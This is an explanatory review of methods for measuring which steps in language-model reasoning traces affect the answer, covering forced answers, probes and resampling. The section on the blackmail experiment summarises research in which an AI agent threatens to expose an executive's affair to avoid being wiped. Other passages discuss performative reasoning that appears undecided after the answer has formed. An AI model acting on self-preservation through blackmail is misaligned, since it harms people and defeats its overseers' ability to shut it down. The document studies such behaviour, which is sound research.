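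Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest, so most of these traces had one dominant jump. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma typically reached it after 13–23% of the trace's tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without changing it. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so the wording gives little indication that the answer is settled.

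These results exclude traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also exclude traces where a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one, such as 420 and 49, because the researchers measured confidence using only the first token. This last filter removed about 9% of traces on average, but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025.

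The selection makes a large rise more likely, because every remaining trace gained at least 0.5 in confidence somewhere. It also leaves mostly traces that end in a correct answer. Sharp boundaries may be much less common for wrong answers, which mostly formed gradually in Du and colleagues' long-reasoning model. Because the filters remove questions the model can answer immediately, the results probably understate how much reasoning is redundant in ordinary use.

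### Corrupting the numbers on each side

If the text after the boundary has no influence, damaging it should not change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 by shifting a random share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5 and then forcing the model to answer.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives, corruption before the boundary | Answer survives, corruption after it |
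|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased towards their conclusion because the two conditions differ in more than where the damage is. When the researchers corrupted the text before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, which left the model with only damaged reasoning. When they corrupted the text after the boundary, the model still had the whole undamaged derivation. A fairer test would keep the full trace in both conditions. Also, when half the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model does not entirely ignore that part of the trace.

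### Detecting the boundary while the model is writing

Forcing an answer after every sentence is slow during normal use, so Scalena and colleagues trained their probes on MATH-500 to predict the three stages from the activations at the end of recent sentences. They tested the probes on held-out MATH-500 problems and on the other three datasets. A probe fires once it predicts a final guess for two sentences in a row.

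| Model | Test data | Detected | Fired early | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 6–35% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Other three | 98–99% | 0% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 13–55% |

The probe's detection rates look better than its precision. On MATH-500, the probe for Qwen3-14B fired on the exact boundary sentence in only 4% of traces, and its median delay was 19%, apparently as a share of the trace. That delay is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary, so the rate probably counts any firing that isn't early. Gemma's 62% is also puzzling, because the appendix gives 95% for the best probe on the same model.

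The researchers also used the probe to stop gpt-oss-20b early. On MATH-500, stopping at the first final-guess prediction saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of full-trace accuracy. Stopping after five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Results on new kinds of problem were mixed. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. Still, stopping with the probe worked better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, so the probe must use information specific to each trace.

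### Performative reasoning

A trace can continue after the answer is settled without hiding it, for instance by stating the answer and then checking it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower problem called performative reasoning, in which the model's activations already encode a confident final answer while the text reads as if the question were still undecided.

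One comparison covered three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace. A probe pools activations across all the tokens so far, a forced answer comes from stopping the trace and making the model answer, and a monitor is a separate language model that reads only the text and may decline to name an answer. If the probe is right much earlier than the monitor, the activations contain the answer before it is evident from the text.

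For DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, the gap was large on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, even though the probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the monitor improved together.

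Boppana and colleagues measure the difference with a performativity rate, which compares how fast the two accuracies rise over the trace and is near zero when they rise together. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227, so the text can still lag on harder questions. The rate also depends on the monitor, since a more cautious one identifies the answer later.

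Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, which seems to contradict this. Their filters explain at least part of the disagreement, because they dropped questions that the model could answer without reasoning, and this removed the easy recall questions on which the performative gap is largest.

Backtracking and sudden realisations help test whether written reasoning is genuine, because a model producing reasoning only for show might write them regardless of its confidence. Boppana and colleagues report that they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux are less clear-cut. Traces in which the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout had 0.020 such steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Individual turning points also didn't reliably coincide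 with shifts in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model has changed its answer.

Evidence from arithmetic supports the view that models compute some answers as they write. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe could read the value of A only 18% of the time, but during the chain it was almost always right. Replacing activations within the chain with those from a different problem changed the final answer, but replacing them in the problem statement did not.

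Kudo and colleagues studied ordinary language models that weren't trained to reason at length, using short chains in a format set by worked examples. Their results show that an answer can depend on the chain, but they don't cover the long stretches of checking that reasoning models write after reaching an answer.

### The True-Thinking Score

A forced answer can also serve to score individual steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, change a step slightly, usually by shifting its numbers, and measure how much the probability of the model's final answer changes when they force an answer immediately afterwards. They do this twice for each step:

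- The necessity term N is the probability with the original step minus the probability with the altered one, when all earlier steps are intact.
- The sufficiency term S is the same difference when the earlier steps have been altered too.

The True-Thinking Score averages their sizes and ignores their signs:

TTS = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

Suppose a trace about the coat ends with the check "100 − 25 = 75". With the earlier steps intact, changing the check to "100 − 27 = 73" lowers the probability of 75 only from 0.98 to 0.97, so N is 0.01. With the earlier steps also altered, the probability is 0.60 with the original check and 0.15 with the altered one, so S is 0.45. The score is 0.23. The check can lead the model to the right answer when the earlier work is wrong, but necessity alone would make it look useless.

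Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps alternated throughout the trace, which doesn't fit a simple division into useful early steps and redundant later ones.

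Deleting steps gives an independent test of the scores. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and prompted it again with the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened traces and report that this cut its reasoning on MATH by 66%, but their token counts fell from 732 to 488, a cut of 33%.

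The score works better for calculations than for plans. A plan such as "I'll apply the two changes one after the other" has no digits to shift, so testing it requires a different kind of edit.

### Labels that need a causal test

Changes in the answer's probability around a step can be an unreliable guide to what that step does, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. In nine models on seven benchmarks, they estimated the probability of the correct answer at each step by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate activations. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps.

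The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping categories. In the largest, "confabulated steps" (58.0% of cases), the probability hardly changes. In another, "hidden reasoning", the probability jumps without any matching change in the text. To test whether the categories have different effects, they took traces that fell into only one category, cut them at a flagged step and forced an answer. As controls, they cut the same traces one or two steps away from the flagged step and at a random step.

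The results did not support a causal reading of the five categories. The researchers had predicted that cutting at hidden reasoning would lower accuracy, but accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than at the neighbouring cut. "Contradictory states" had only 38 usable traces, too few to draw a conclusion. The remaining two categories never occurred alone, so the researchers could not test them.

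Cutting at confabulated steps worked better, but only on some tasks. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than with a random cut and 2.8 points higher than with a neighbouring cut. The smaller figure is more informative because the researchers cut at the flagged step where the answer was most probable, so a random cut was more likely to fall before the answer had formed. The advantage over a neighbouring cut was 8.0 points on a logical deduction task and about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Li and colleagues therefore call their taxonomy descriptive.

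### What a forced answer cannot show

The phrase that forces an answer also interrupts a model that might otherwise have kept reasoning. In the smaller DeepSeek models that Boppana and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy rose over the trace while the accuracy of forced answers stayed about the same. At least in those models, a forced answer can miss information that the activations already contain.

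Calling a check useless because it comes after the boundary is also risky. Researchers locate the boundary using the finished trace's final answer. Suppose a model always checks its work and finds an error 5% of the time. In the other 95% of traces, the check changes nothing and falls in the epiphenomenal part. When the check finds an error, the correction moves the boundary later, and the check counts as useful reasoning. Checking therefore looks redundant in most traces even though it raises accuracy. Measuring its value requires many rollouts from the point just before the check.

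More fundamentally, truncation tests whether a prefix is enough for the answer, not whether the model needed a particular step to get there. In the coat table, the remark about the raised price lifts the probability of 75 from 0.58 to 0.95. But if the model would have subtracted a quarter of 100 anyway, leaving out the remark would not change the answer.

Early plans have the opposite problem, because forced answers can understate their importance. Right after "I'll apply the two changes one after the other", a forced answer may still be 80, because the model has done no arithmetic yet. But if nearly every rollout from that point ends in 75, the plan has largely determined the answer. Forced answers would attribute the result to the later multiplication instead. So would the True-Thinking Score, which also relies on answers forced immediately after each step. This may be one reason Zhao and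 colleagues found higher scores later in the trace. It also means that forced answers and resampling can rank the same steps quite differently.

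## Resampling from a step to measure its effect on the answer

In resampling, the researcher draws one set of rollouts that keeps a step and another in which the model writes something else there, then compares the answers. Because the model can carry out its plans before it answers, resampling can detect effects that forced answers miss.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues call their version of this comparison counterfactual importance. For each sentence in a trace, they do the following:

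1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and draw 100 rollouts, so that the model writes a new sentence there and continues to an answer.
2. Draw another 100 rollouts from just after the original sentence.
3. Go back to the rollouts from the earlier cut and discard those whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the answers in the remaining rollouts and the answers in the rollouts that kept the sentence.

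As a formula, for a sentence S:

importance(S) = D(P_different ‖ P_kept)

P_different is the distribution of answers when the model replaces S with a sentence that has a different meaning, and P_kept is the distribution when S stays. Bogdan and colleagues call the same divergence resampling importance when replacements similar in meaning to S are not discarded.

Suppose a researcher draws 100 rollouts from just before the remark "The cut applies to the raised price" in the coat problem. In 40 of them, the model makes the same remark in other words, and 36 of those reach the right answer of 75 euros. In the other 60, it writes something different, and 30 of those reach 75. With the original remark in place, 90% of rollouts succeed. Filtering out the 40 rollouts that repeat the remark leaves a comparison between 50% and 90%, which gives the 0.51 nats calculated earlier. Without the filter,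 the comparison is between 66% and 90%, and the divergence is only 0.21 nats, because 40 of the 100 rollouts still contain the remark in other words.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes a failed experiment in which the researchers made four kinds of edit to single steps, including deletion, and left the rest of the chain unchanged. The edits revealed little about which steps were important. The researchers blame redundancy, since the model could still work out the right answer from the other steps. Resampling reduces this problem because the model rewrites everything after the cut. It doesn't remove the problem, because the model may write the missing content again, as Macar and colleagues point out.

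The source of the replacement step also affects what the score measures. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step with a corrupted or incompatible one and lets the model continue from there. A step scores highly if corrupting it repeatedly turns a correct trace into a wrong one. On ten questions, pruning traces by this score raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, which the paper interprets as evidence of substantial redundancy. Part of that rise is automatic, since removing low-scoring steps raises the average of the rest. Corrupting a step also measures how well the model recovers from an error, whereas counterfactual importance measures what happens when the model itself takes a different route.

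### Why plans outrank calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied both forced answers and resampling to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the DeepSeek model they used throughout. They used the 20 traces described earlier, from 10 competition problems. For forced answers, they made the model answer 100 times after every sentence and measured how much each sentence shifted the distribution of answers.

Active computation had the largest average effect on forced answers, but under resampling, plan generation and uncertainty management (which includes backtracking) consistently scored higher than active computation and fact retrieval. Among the rarer categories, problem setup scored moderately high, self-checking scored lower, and final answers scored lowest of all.

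Invented figures for the coat show how the same trace can produce both rankings.

| Trace cut after | Forced answers of 75 | Rollouts ending in 75 |
|---|---|---|
| "The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%." | 10% | 40% |
| "I'll apply the two changes one after the other." | 12% | 88% |
| "80 × 1.25 = 100." | 55% | 89% |
| "100 − 25 = 75." | 98% | 99% |

The plan raises the share of correct forced answers by only 2 percentage points, but it raises the success rate of the rollouts by 48 points, because the model nearly always goes on to do both calculations correctly. The calculations are necessary for the answer, but they add little to the rollout success rate because, once the plan was written, the model was already very likely to do them correctly.

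The resampled sentences in *Thought Anchors* fit this explanation. The model usually replaced a calculation with something close to the original, but it was much more likely to write something different in place of a plan or an expression of doubt. It often replaced a plan with a sentence from another category.

The filter is unlikely to have produced the ranking, because it increases the measured effect most for sentences that the model usually restates. This favours calculations over plans, yet calculations still ranked lower. An appendix to the paper suggests that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences the model keeps restating. The coat example suggests the opposite, since including the restatements lowered the divergence between the two distributions from 0.51 to 0.21 nats.

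A sentence's position in the trace may explain part of the ranking, because an early sentence has more of the reasoning left to influence. Problem setup, which scored moderately high, comes on average about 10% of the way through a trace, while final answers, which scored lowest, come about 90% of the way through. Separating function from position would require comparing plans and calculations that occur equally far into their traces.

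The researchers repeated the resampling with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same 10 problems, again with 10 correct and 10 incorrect traces. Plans and uncertainty management again scored higher than calculations and recalled facts.

### The hexadecimal problem

One of the 20 traces shows the difference between the two methods in detail. The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the first digit contributes three bits and the other four contribute 16. Counting four bits for all five digits gives the wrong answer, 20.

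The model begins with the shortcut. By sentence 8 it has multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20 bits, and it repeats that result in sentence 11. The share of rollouts reaching the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes another method: "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The share of correct rollouts then rises sharply, and no other sentence in the trace has higher counterfactual importance than sentence 13.

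The model carries out that proposal in the rest of the trace. It computes the decimal value, 419,430, and notes that it lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits. It reaches this result in sentence 41 and immediately notices the conflict with its earlier count of 20. It then checks the conversion again, finds no mistake, and in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros might explain the difference.

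Forced answers don't reveal the turning point at sentence 13. Their accuracy there is zero because the only result in the text so far is 20 bits.

Reading the trace could also mislead. The success rate was still falling at sentence 12, which is about whether "there's any leading zero that might affect the bit count", and the sentence that raised it doesn't mention zeros. Many readers would pick sentence 12 as the turning point because leading zeros are exactly the flaw in the shortcut.

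Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote at position 13 when they resampled. In the two that led to the right answer, the model set out to convert the whole number. The other three led to a wrong answer. In one of these, the model started from the first digit and wrote it as 0110, keeping the leading zero that it should have dropped.

Bogdan and Macar overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write in their post that it determines the content of all the sentences after it. The rollouts became unanimous only after sentence 73, so the model could still go wrong while it was trying to reconcile 19 with 20. One of the two successful replacements also proposed converting to decimal, so the model sometimes found the same method without that particular sentence.

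### Advantage and self-advantage

Du and colleagues measure a step's effect with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards. The value of a prefix, V, is the probability that a rollout from it ends in a chosen outcome. Q is the same probability once the model has added a particular step. The step's advantage is the difference:

A = Q − V

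The chosen outcome can be the correct answer or whatever answer the original trace gave, right or wrong. In the second case, the difference is called self-advantage. Suppose a trace about the coat ends in 80 euros, and the sentence "The two changes cancel out" lowers the chance of 75, the correct answer, from 50% to 10% and raises the chance of 80 from 50% to 90%. The sentence's advantage for correctness is −0.4 and its self-advantage is +0.4. Self-advantage is more useful for explaining what the model did, and Du and colleagues use it for most of their results.

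Advantage includes rollouts in which the model restates the step, so it is smaller than the filtered difference. In the coat example, the remark about the raised price has a Q of 0.90, and rollouts with a different sentence succeed half the time. The model restates the remark in 40% of rollouts, so the value of the prefix is

V = 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66

The advantage is 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24, while the filtered difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If r is the share of rollouts that restate the step, and Q′ is the success rate after a different one, then V = r × Q + (1 − r) × Q′, and subtracting this from Q gives

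A = (1 − r) × (Q − Q′)

Dividing the advantage by 1 − r therefore recovers the filtered difference: 0.24 ÷ 0.6 = 0.40. Du and colleagues prove this for exact repetitions of a step. With a looser test of similarity, the result holds only if the restatements succeed as often as the original step, as they do in this example.

The two measures can differ greatly. If the model restates a calculation 99% of the time, the same filtered difference of 0.40 corresponds to an advantage of only 0.004. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly when resampled from any point in its chain. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically necessary but still has an advantage of zero, because the model would have worked it out anyway. They argue that zero is the right score because the step doesn't make the outcome easier to predict.

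Advantage is better for finding where a trace departed from what the model usually does, such as the point where an unusual failure began, while the filtered difference is better for finding which steps the answer depends on, including those the model almost always takes. Reporting the share of restatements alongside either measure lets readers estimate the other.

Du and colleagues also prefer advantage to KL divergence because advantage has a sign and isn't affected by shifts among answers that don't matter to the analyst. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 50% both before and after a step, while two wrong answers swap their probabilities of 40% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, nearly as high as for the remark about the raised price, but the advantage for correctness is zero. KL divergence is still useful in a first scan, when the analyst doesn't know which answers to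 watch.

### How often a step changes the outcome

Du and colleagues used changepoint detection to pool rollouts and looked for steps that changed the probability of the trace's own answer by more than 0.1. These consequential steps made up about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. In the long-reasoning mode, they found 617 in 731 responses, or fewer than one per response. Consequential steps tended to have large effects, with a median change of about 0.31 across all the models.

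Consequential steps are rare partly because of the method. If an answer becomes more likely gradually, over 20 steps for example, none of those steps may count as consequential. With long reasoning on, 59% of wrong answers built up gradually and 24% arrived mostly through one step. Another 12% were likely from the start, compared with 1–3% with long reasoning off.

The researchers also sorted responses by how the chance of a correct answer changed from step to step. They called a step's value high if at least 32 of its 50 rollouts succeeded, which is enough to be confident that the true rate is above one half. Long reasoning raised the share of responses with a high value from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%, and almost all of that increase came from a fall in the share whose value was never high. Rescues in the middle of a trace contributed little to the improvement. Du and colleagues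 conclude that with long reasoning, or with a larger model, more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

Every rollout from the first step includes a full chain of reasoning, so a high value there means that the model reliably reasons its way to the right answer. It may still be unable to answer correctly without that reasoning. For example, a model that always finds the coat's price by writing out both calculations has a value of 100% before it starts, even if it would wrongly say 80 when forced to answer at once. Forcing an answer at the start tests for this. If the forced answer is right, the model may not need the chain. If it is wrong but nearly all rollouts succeed, the model depends on writing some such chain, but not on chance choices within it.

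The results by category only partly match those in *Thought Anchors*. In correct responses with long reasoning on, calculations and uncertainty management were the most likely to be consequential. Uncertainty management ranked first on two years of AIME problems, and calculations on the easier GSM8K. With long reasoning off, uncertainty management and self-checking ranked highest. In incorrect responses, the most consequential category was the final answer, which had the lowest importance in *Thought Anchors*. Du and colleagues suspect that the model without long reasoning often makes up its wrong answer at the end.

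Several differences in design could explain the mismatch. Du and colleagues divided responses at blank lines, counted steps above a threshold instead of averaging KL divergences, and did not filter out restatements. They also included problems that the model nearly always solved. Uncertainty management ranks near the top in both studies despite these differences, so there is better evidence that backtracking and doubt are important than that plans are.

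### Picking out important steps from the text

Rollouts take a lot of compute, and a language model that could find the important steps by reading the reasoning would need much less. The two self-checks in the geometry problem suggest why this is hard. Only one affected the answer, and although it is more specific than the other, it reads like any other guess about where a mistake might be.

Du and colleagues tested two types of model for estimating a step's advantage, judges and critics, on responses that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with long reasoning off. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each received the question, the full response and one step, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. To make the critics, the researchers fine-tuned the same four models on rollout data from five sets of mathematics problems to predict the value after each step. The difference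 between neighbouring predictions was the estimated advantage.

The researchers ranked the steps by estimated importance and compared the ranking with the consequential steps found through rollouts. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are selected. Selecting more steps raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the whole ranking, and a perfect score is 1.

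A random ranking scores roughly 0.02, about the share of steps that are consequential; this is the prevalence baseline. Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, the researchers ranked steps using half of the rollouts. That ranking scored about 0.6 against labels from the other half.

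The best judge scored 0.065 on held-out data from the same problem sets and 0.080 on AMC 23, a competition the critics had not trained on. Both scores are several times the baseline but far below the ceiling. When the judges instead estimated the probability of the final answer at each step, and the researchers subtracted neighbouring estimates, even the largest did no better than chance.

Fine-tuning helped much more on incorrect responses than on correct ones, as the critics' scores on the held-out data show.

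| Measure | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for the area | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

On incorrect responses, more than half of the steps that a critic ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, which is close to the ceiling set by the labels. Precision fell to about half the ceiling when the selection grew to the top 2% of steps. On correct responses, precision was low throughout. The critic's size made little difference, and the pattern was similar for responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. On long-reasoning responses, the critics scored 0.037–0.066 on held-out data, compared with a baseline of 0.005 and a ceiling of about 0.3.

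Du and colleagues conclude that a step's importance can only partly be judged from its text. They acknowledge that the critics' success on incorrect responses may be partly due to an easy cue, because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the final answer. The asymmetry also depends on the outcome they chose. When they repeated the test with advantage for correctness instead of self-advantage, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to the baseline for each, though their scores were low overall.

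The text may still contain the information despite the low scores, since a critic with more training data might find it. But advantage also depends on what the model would have written otherwise, and a single trace contains little evidence about that. For now, a critic can help decide which steps of a wrong answer to resample first, but finding which step led to a correct answer still requires running the rollouts.

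### Choices that change the result

Counterfactual importance depends on what counts as a different meaning. Bogdan and colleagues measured similarity with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding network that turns each sentence into 384 numbers. According to an appendix, they set the threshold at the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements pass the filter, though many more pass for some sentences than for others.

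The threshold can misclassify sentences in both directions. "The cut applies to the raised price" and "The cut applies to the original price" lead to different answers, but they share nearly all their words, so an embedding may well place them close together. The filter would then discard the replacement that best shows why the remark matters. A short restatement of a long sentence can also fall below 0.8 and count as different, which makes the original look less important. Du and colleagues did not test a filtered version of advantage because they thought it was too hard to decide when two steps differ. Bogdan and Macar have published their rollouts, so other researchers can recompute the scores at several thresholds without sampling again and read some of the pairs near the cutoff.

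The filter may also leave very few rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements differ from the original. If the model restates a sentence in 95 of 100 rollouts, only five remain to estimate the success rate without it. If that rate is near 50%, its standard error is about 0.22. Using advantage doesn't solve this. With success rates of 90% and 50% again, the advantage would be 0.02 and its standard error about 0.04, so the effect would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Both measures need many more rollouts that start before the sentence.

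Small samples also push KL divergence upwards. When a step has no effect and there are two possible answers, the expected estimate is roughly

½ × (1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rollouts without and with the step. With 100 on each side, this is 0.01 nats. With only 10 left after filtering, it is 0.055 nats. A sentence that the model usually restates can therefore look more important than one it rarely restates, even if neither has any effect.

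The amount an analyst adds to avoid zero counts can change the result even more. Suppose all 100 rollouts with a step give the right answer, compared with 45 of the 50 remaining rollouts without it. Adding 1 to every count gives a KL divergence of 0.18 nats, and adding 0.01 gives 0.60 nats. The difference in success rate is 10 percentage points in the raw counts and needs no correction. Bogdan and colleagues don't state a rule for zero counts, so anyone reproducing their scores should check the published code. A study that relies on KL divergence should report the amount added and check whether a different amount changes the ranking of steps.

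The category results in *Thought Anchors* come from only 10 problems, and thousands of sentences from 20 traces can't make up for that. The second model is also a limited test of whether the results generalise, because it was given the same problems, which the researchers had selected by the first model's success rate. DeepSeek also trained both models on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, so the two may share patterns of planning and backtracking that other reasoning models lack.

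Du and colleagues used 180 problems with 10 responses to each, but their results with long reasoning come from a single 1.7-billion-parameter model on three of the six problem sets. They also left out the longest 19% of that model's responses. A much stronger model would solve most of these problems every time. To test whether backtracking matters as much in such a model, researchers would need problems that it sometimes fails. Its traces on those problems are likely to be much longer and take much more compute to resample.

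## Removing a step that the model keeps restating

Counterfactual importance excludes rollouts in which the model immediately restates the removed sentence, but includes those in which it writes something else first and makes the same remark ten sentences later. In those rollouts, removing the sentence only delays the idea, so the outcomes stay close to those of the original trace and the sentence looks less important than it is.

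In the coat example, the model replaced "The cut applies to the raised price" with something different in 60 rollouts, and 30 of those still reached 75 euros. Suppose the model makes the remark later in 25 of the 60, and 24 of those succeed. The remark never appears in the other 35, and only 6 of them succeed. Comparing only these 35 with the rollouts that kept the remark, which succeed 90% of the time, lowers the success rate without the remark from 50% to 17% and raises the KL divergence from 0.51 to 1.47 nats.

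Macar and colleagues introduced two measures for this problem. Resilience is the number of interventions needed before an idea stays out of the trace, and counterfactual++ importance is the effect on the outcome once the idea stays out.

### Counting how often an idea returns

The procedure for resilience repeats the same cut wherever the idea comes back:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
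2. Compare the target with each new sentence, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and find the closest match.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the count, move the cut to the matching sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence passes the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the model at first leaves out the remark about the raised price, but six sentences later writes "The 25% comes off the higher price". The researcher cuts the trace there and resamples, and nothing like the remark appears. The pseudocode returns a resilience of one, because the idea came back once. The paper's verbal definition gives two, because it took two interventions to remove the idea. This difference doesn't affect rankings, but figures from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies used the same count.

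The threshold is the median similarity in the data, and applying it to the closest match can make a sentence near the start of a trace look resilient just because a lot of text follows it. If each unrelated sentence has a 5% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 40% with 10 later sentences and 92% with 50. Comparing each target with unrelated sentences from other traces would show how many matches to expect by chance.

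High resilience also doesn't show that an idea affects the answer. To find out, the researcher has to measure what happens when the idea never returns:

importance++(S) = D(P_absent ‖ P_kept)

As before, P_kept is the distribution of answers when sentence S stays. P_absent is the distribution of answers across rollouts in which the model writes something different in place of S and no later sentence resembles S.

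### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the organisation that deploys them. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. It learns from the inbox that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, plans to wipe it at 5 pm, seven minutes after the session begins. It also learns that he is having an affair he is desperate to keep secret. The rest of the leadership is in a board meeting until the evening. The system prompt instructs the model to analyse how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

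The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model from Nvidia and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. A judge model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers used another prompt to label each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

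Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models. Their content disappeared after about 1 to 4 rounds, and removing it completely changed the outcome distribution by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans, such as emailing Kyle with a threat to expose the affair, were harder to remove, and removing them changed the distribution more. Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly even across categories, so the difference appeared only under complete removal.

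The labelling rules make the low figure for self-preservation more convincing. The labelling model had to count any plan that emphasized survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's measured effect.

The absolute values are harder to interpret. If two outcomes are each near 50%, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 nats corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. But as noted earlier, with 100 rollouts on each side, sampling noise alone produces about 0.01 nats for two outcomes, or 0.05 for six common ones. The reported values are well below this, which suggests that nearly all rollouts at these positions ended the same way, or that the researchers pooled or smoothed the counts. If the model was already almost certain to blackmail Kyle, no sentence at that position could have had much effect. Reporting the blackmail rate before each sentence would show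 whether this was the case.

### Stated motives and actual motives

In their conference abstract, Macar and colleagues write that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". In the paper's discussion, they more cautiously call the result a null finding, meaning they found no evidence that these sentences have an outsized effect. They don't claim to have settled whether current models act to preserve themselves, because resampling only tests the text, and a model's activations may contain a motive it never writes down. They still consider the result suggestive, since a model working through a complicated situation often needs to write out its goals.

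The cautious reading fits the experiment better. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, so the model may still plan how to stop the wipe without saying why. Testing the motive itself would mean changing the prompt, for instance by removing the wipe and keeping the affair, and checking whether the model still threatens Kyle. *Model Incrimination* studies how to tell malign intent from benign causes such as confusion, using six test environments in which agents do something concerning. It likewise starts an investigation by generating competing hypotheses about the behaviour.

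Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces and found almost no change in the blackmail rate. But every trace they started from had ended in blackmail, so the rate may have had little room to rise.

Repeating the experiment on newer models may be difficult. Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail evaluations, and if a model never blackmails anyone, researchers have no variation to explain.

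### How filtering can create an effect

Keeping only the rollouts in which an idea never returns can make a sentence look important when it has no effect on the answer. Suppose a trace about the coat contains the sentence "Let me write down each price". With or without this sentence, half of the rollouts work out the prices one at a time and are right 90% of the time. The other half assume that the two changes cancel and are right 20% of the time, so the overall success rate is 55% in both cases.

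Now suppose that after the cut, the careful rollouts always restate the sentence in some form and the careless ones never do. Filtering for rollouts without the sentence then leaves only the careless half. Their success rate is 20%, compared with 55% when the sentence stays, so the KL divergence is 0.26 nats even though the sentence has no effect. This happens because whether the idea returns depends on which approach the model takes after the cut.

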